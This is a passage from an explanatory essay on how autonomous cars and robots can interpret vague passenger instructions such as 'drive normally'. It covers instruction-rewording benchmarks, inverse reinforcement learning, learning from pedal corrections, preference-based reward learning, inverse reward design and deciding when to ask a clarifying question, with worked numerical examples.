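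Removing details isn't really a change of wording, though. The paper classes "Make a turn up ahead" as keeping the original goal, but a car that turns right has followed the instruction. Its route completion falls because the test compares it with a left turn that the instruction no longer mentions. With an instruction this underspecified, asking "Left or right?" would be better than making either turn, but the benchmark can't reward it.

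Some of the differences may also be chance. Typing errors generated from templates raised LMDrive's overall driving score on the longer routes from 35.63 to 45.07, while typing errors written by GPT-4o lowered it to 30.59. It's hard to see why one set of misspellings should help and another hurt. *Language2Drive* ran each wording with only one seed, so chance may explain some of its differences too. SimLingo completed 15 instructions under at least one of three wordings, and for nine of them the result differed between wordings. Before attributing a difference to the wording, an engineer should repeat the original instruction several times to see how much the driving varies when the wording stays the same.

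For "drive normally", she could try "just drive like you usually do", "normal driving, please" and a version with a typo. She should compare speed, following distance and sideways movement across the runs. Checking only whether the car reaches its destination is too coarse, since it could get there at 38 or 56 km/h.

### The passenger's own verdict

None of these tests includes a person who gave an instruction and then rode in the car. PDM-Lite is a program, and Sun and colleagues' annotators judged recordings of other people's driving in which nobody had given an instruction. The annotators were also asked about reasonable driving, which is broader than normal driving. A car that does 38 km/h on an empty 50 km/h road may be reasonable and still annoy a passenger who asked it to drive normally.

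The recordings are also silent and only two seconds long, so they aren't enough to check some of the criteria. They miss slow weaves, as the model car's log did, and can't show whether the average speed over a trip was right. A jolt that a passenger feels in her neck may not be visible on video.

A more direct test would have passengers say "drive normally", ride for twenty minutes and press a button whenever the car does something they didn't mean. The engineer could then check whether the car fails the criteria at the same moments. She would still have to be careful about assuming that passengers approve whenever they don't press the button, because a passenger who is reading won't press it when the car follows a van at 6 m.

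## Learning the style from people, or asking them

When a passenger presses the button because the car took a bend too fast, the engineer learns that a number is wrong but not what it should be. A program could infer better numbers from how people drive or which drives they prefer. It could also treat the engineer's numbers as a clue to what she wanted, or the car could ask the passenger.

### Working backwards from a person's driving

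A controller starts with cost weights and looks for the cheapest drive. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's drives and looks for the weights that would explain them. In a common version, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, build on, people usually choose cheap drives but not always the cheapest:

probability of a drive = e^(−cost) / the sum of e^(−cost) over all possible drives

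Suppose a driver can take a 60 m bend with a 40 m radius at one of three speeds. The cost is the time in seconds plus c times the lateral acceleration, and the program has to find c. It compares what each value predicts with ten bends the driver actually took:

| Speed (km/h) | Time (s) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Predicted, c = 0 | Predicted, c = 1 | Predicted, c = 2 | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
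| 30 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4% | 30% | 71% | 3 of 10 |
| 40 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 24% | 45% | 26% | 5 of 10 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 2 of 10 |

The driver's lateral acceleration averages 3.0 m/s². The predicted averages are 4.3, 3.1 and 2.1 m/s², so the best value of c is slightly above 1. When there are more weights to find, the program matches the average of each quantity in the same way.

An engineer can read c, but she can't tell from it why the driver slowed down. Perhaps hedges hid the road ahead. If the cost function has no term for visibility, the program will attribute the caution to lateral acceleration, and the car will take open bends too slowly as well. Data from ten dry bends also doesn't show how the driver would take wet ones.

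### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Copying someone's driving makes sense only if they would accept it as a passenger. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 15 km track. In the second, they rode through four of the same traffic situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own and another student's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out quirks of the simulator's controls so that nobody would recognise their own driving. They scored how defensive each style was using measures such as following distance and speed through turns.

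Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation, and the preferred styles were significantly more defensive overall (p = 0.012). But in each situation, 80 to 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, though 46 to 67% failed to identify their own driving. One student, unknowingly describing their own drive, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

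The evidence that the students preferred a more defensive style is fairly weak. The difference was significant in only two of the four situations, and in one of the others they chose, on average, a style more aggressive than their own. The main test also seems to treat about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the braking or the bends.

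Later studies haven't settled the question. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found that only some participants preferred a style like their own, while most preferred a passive style that adapted to other traffic, but only 47% clearly noticed general differences between the styles. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, describe a consensus in earlier research that mimicking the driver improves comfort and other parts of the experience, but they suspect the benefit varies with trust and the weather. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite two studies on each side and call the research inconclusive.

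A person's own driving therefore seems a reasonable starting point but a doubtful target, especially for a passenger who uses "normal" to mean proper driving. *MAVERIC* (2023) uses it roughly as a starting point, learning a user's style and then adjusting the car relative to it. The doubt applies to *Drive My Way*, where Wang and colleagues count resemblance to a driver's habits as success.

### Learning from corrections

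Schwager and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, avoid the problem by learning from what drivers do while the automated system is running. Their system controls only speed. It keeps to the limit and slows down for bends, and the driver can override it with the pedals. After each trip, a program adjusts the speeds for that stretch of road:

1. It moves the start of each pedal correction earlier, by up to three seconds, because people react late.
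2. It averages the driver's speed with the system's, because people tend to overreact.
3. It smooths the result.

If the system drives at 60 km/h on a stretch of road and the driver pushes it to 70, it will drive at about 65 there on the next trip. If she pushes it to 70 again, it will drive at about 67.5 on the following trip.

The researchers tested this with 43 people in a moving simulator, on a winding country road:

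| Measure | Original system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with a correction | 54.7% | 23.0% |

Everyone tried the original system first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The drop in corrections also comes partly from how the researchers counted them. If a driver raised the set speed, the learning system stored the new speed, which then no longer counted as a correction. Still, 40 of the 43 drivers preferred the learned speeds, and practice alone seems unlikely to explain that.

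The most common complaint was that the system didn't show the reason for the car's speed. The display could show a legal limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of earlier corrections. Several people rated the original system higher overall for this reason, even though they preferred the learned speeds. The system also learned from accidental pedal presses, and it could learn to exceed the speed limit. This learned style is one of the easier ones to check because it is just a speed for each point on the road, but the driver needs to see that speed.

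### Choosing between two drives

People may also find it hard to demonstrate the driving they want. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues therefore asked people which of two drives they preferred (*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2017). The program picks each pair so that the answer will rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

Many such systems rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) traces to a 1952 paper. If R is the reward a person gives a drive, then:

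chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If drives A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The model allows for people who change their minds or press the wrong button, mostly when the two rewards are close.

Suppose a brisk drive has a slowness cost of 1 and a discomfort cost of 4, while a gentle drive has costs of 3 and 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the two costs with a minus sign. The program starts with three equally likely ideas about the passenger's weights, and then she chooses the gentle drive:

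| Weights (slowness, discomfort) | Reward, brisk | Reward, gentle | Chance of choosing gentle | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | −1.6 | −2.6 | 27% | 33% | 15% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 | 62% | 33% | 35% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | −3.4 | −1.4 | 88% | 33% | 50% |

The program updates the belief in each row by multiplying the old belief by the chance of the answer she gave, then rescaling the three results to add up to 100%. The average weight on slowness falls from 0.5 to 0.4. One answer changes the weights only a little, so the program needs many answers.

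In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to set a model predictive controller's weights on speed, acceleration and motion sickness. The weight on collision risk stays fixed. They tested the system on three simulated passengers, each at low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. Average satisfaction rose in seven of the nine cases. Each case took 256 one-minute drives, so a real passenger would have to ride for more than four hours.

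One simulated passenger, Zoey, likes speed until her motion sickness reaches 1 on a ten-point scale, and then hates the ride. In the high-susceptibility case, her motion sickness stayed above 1 for nearly eight seconds in one of her four test drives after training. Weights alone can't express "never above 1", so the controller also needs a limit on motion sickness.

The weights can also mislead an engineer who reads them. These are the ones the system learned for another passenger, Bob:

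| Bob's susceptibility | Speed | Motion sickness | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.059 |
| Medium | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.152 |
| High | 0.550 | 0.027 | 0.423 |

The formula for Bob's satisfaction is the same in all three rows, although the last row suggests that he hardly minds motion sickness when he is most prone to it. Mo and colleagues explain that acceleration also causes sickness, so quite different weights can account for similar choices. Checking the drives that the weights produce would be safer.

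### Whose comparisons?

That system assumes that a passenger prefers whichever drive had the higher average emotion score, rather than asking her to compare them. In a real car, that score might come from a sensor that monitors her, so a bad phone call could lower a good drive's score. All of the simulated driving was on a straight three-lane motorway, so the weights might not suit a shopping street.

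*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set aggressiveness with a slider instead of words, partly because "drive a bit faster" has no precise definition. The slider's scale comes from the same preference model, but the comparisons are made by a hand-written rule to save the cost of asking people. The rule treats more speed and more throttle as more aggressive. When another vehicle is within 20 m, it also treats a smaller gap and a larger deviation from the lane as more aggressive. Moving over to give a parked van more room therefore raises one part of the score, although it makes the pass safer. The slider reflects the designers' idea of aggressiveness, and its middle setting is not necessarily normal driving. Liu and colleagues note that users could change the rule or supply human comparisons.

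What a system can learn from people depends on the quantities in its reward. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the reward has seven features, including speed, lane position and distance to other cars. None of them measures acceleration or jerk, so the system could not learn that a passenger dislikes hard braking, however many comparisons it was given. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) adds a feature that a neural network learns from the comparisons. This predicted people's choices better than hand-written features alone, but a learned feature has no name or unit, so an engineer has to work out what it measures.

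Comparing real drives also exposes passengers to bad ones, since the program has to try weights that may turn out unpleasant. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of bad drives by building a virtual passenger from recorded human driving and using it to guide the choice of weights. In simulation, the method also found a good style sooner. However, the style then depends partly on whoever drove in the recordings.

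### Treating the written criterion as evidence

An engineer writes a reward function with certain conditions in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine should treat the function as evidence about what she wanted in those conditions, and stay uncertain about what she wanted in others. They call the problem of working out her true aim "inverse reward design."

Suppose she wrote and tested the reward for "drive normally" on dry roads, and it contains nothing about ice. A reward with a large penalty for driving fast on ice would have produced exactly the same driving in her tests. Her tests therefore can't show whether she left ice out because it doesn't matter or because she didn't think of it. The program keeps several possible rewards, which might score three drives on an icy street like this:

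| Drive | No penalty for ice | Small penalty | Large penalty | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 10 | 7 | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| 25 km/h | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car drives at 45 km/h whether it maximises the reward as written or the average reward, but it slows to 25 km/h if it maximises the worst-case reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world, where a designer had rewarded a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass. Her training map had no lava, but 5% of the test map was lava. The robot often walked into lava when it followed her reward literally, but mostly avoided it when it planned for the worst case. The cautious robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like a familiar surface. The same could happen in a car whose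 software has to label every road as wet or dry.

In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed about the lava. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Similarly, if a car's map gives a speed limit of 80 km/h but its camera reads 50 at roadworks, the car could choose a speed that is acceptable under both.

Caution needs a definition too. In the table, if the large penalty lowered the score for 25 km/h to −1, the car would stop, which could be the most dangerous choice on a motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the results depended on what the robot compared its plans with. A robot that compares them with staying at its starting position tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. Comparing them with the robot's usual behaviour in training worked best in their tests.

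The method also avoids unfamiliar things that are harmless, so a car might refuse to drive on a road surface newly painted red. It can help only if the possible rewards include something close to the engineer's true aim. She can fairly easily list the conditions she tested, but checking thousands of candidate rewards is much harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect machines will need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

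### When a question is worth the interruption

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a table of penalties to decide whether a robot should act, ask or refuse. The penalty is 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one, and 0 for asking about an ambiguous one. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear, the average penalty is 5(1 − p) for acting and p for asking. These are equal at p = 5/6, so the robot should act if it is more than about 83% sure that the instruction is clear, and otherwise ask. At 70%, for example, the average penalty is 1.5 for acting and 0.7 for asking, so it should ask. If the risk is that the instruction is unsafe, the penalty is 20 for wrongly acting and 2 for asking, and the robot needs to be about 95% sure before it acts.

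In a car, even a useful question interrupts the passenger. The next table charges 1 for every question and assumes that the answer settles the matter. The figures are imaginary:

| Instruction | Chance that the car's best guess is right | Cost of a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make a turn up ahead" | 50% | 10 | 5 | Ask |
| "Drive normally", for one short trip | 60% | 2 | 0.8 | Guess |
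| "Drive normally", saved for every trip this year | 60% | 100 | 40 | Ask |

A slightly wrong speed on a short trip does little harm, and the passenger can correct it, so it makes more sense to ask once and save the answer than to ask on every trip.

The calculation depends on a realistic value of p. Derner gets it by asking a language model for ten answers and some graded scores, then fitting these to examples whose correct label is known. Agreement among the ten answers wasn't enough by itself. When all ten agreed, the system couldn't distinguish near-certainty from a confident mistake, and with two of the six model set-ups it never carried out a clear instruction.

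On household instructions, the full method had an average cost of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. It chose to carry out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In new settings, its cost was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher. The tests used written instructions and no physical robot. The method also needs eleven language model outputs per decision. At the 5.5 seconds per answer that the ETH model car needed, eleven in a row would take about a minute, which is too long for deciding how to take an upcoming turn. Derner also offers a version that needs only two outputs.

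A question should be easy to answer as well as informative. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, consider both when a robot must find out which of several similar objects a person means. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, make the same point about comparisons. Most passengers could answer "Was that bend too fast?", but few could answer "Should lateral jerk stay below 1 m/s³?" Some will have no opinion, so a "don't know" button, as in the user study for *ProCompNav* (2026), is better than forcing a choice.

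*When2Talk* (2026) asked 41 people when an in-car agent should speak at once, wait or stay silent. Their reasons included how serious the event was, what the passenger was doing and whether the information would still be useful later. A question about driving style can usually wait for a red light, unlike one about the next turn. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people, mostly in Germany, who gave a car's agent more freedom to change the driving mode than to overtake or start driving. Many passengers may therefore be happy for the car to choose a style and check with them afterwards.

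A passenger's answer can be as vague as the original instruction. If the car asks "Do you want a relaxed ride?" and the passenger says "No, just normal", neither has supplied a number. A better question would be "I'm doing 46 km/h and staying two seconds behind the van. Is that all right?" If she says yes, she has approved figures that she and the engineer can both check later. But her approval covers only this street on a dry morning, so the car still has to decide how much to slow down there in the rain when the school lets out.
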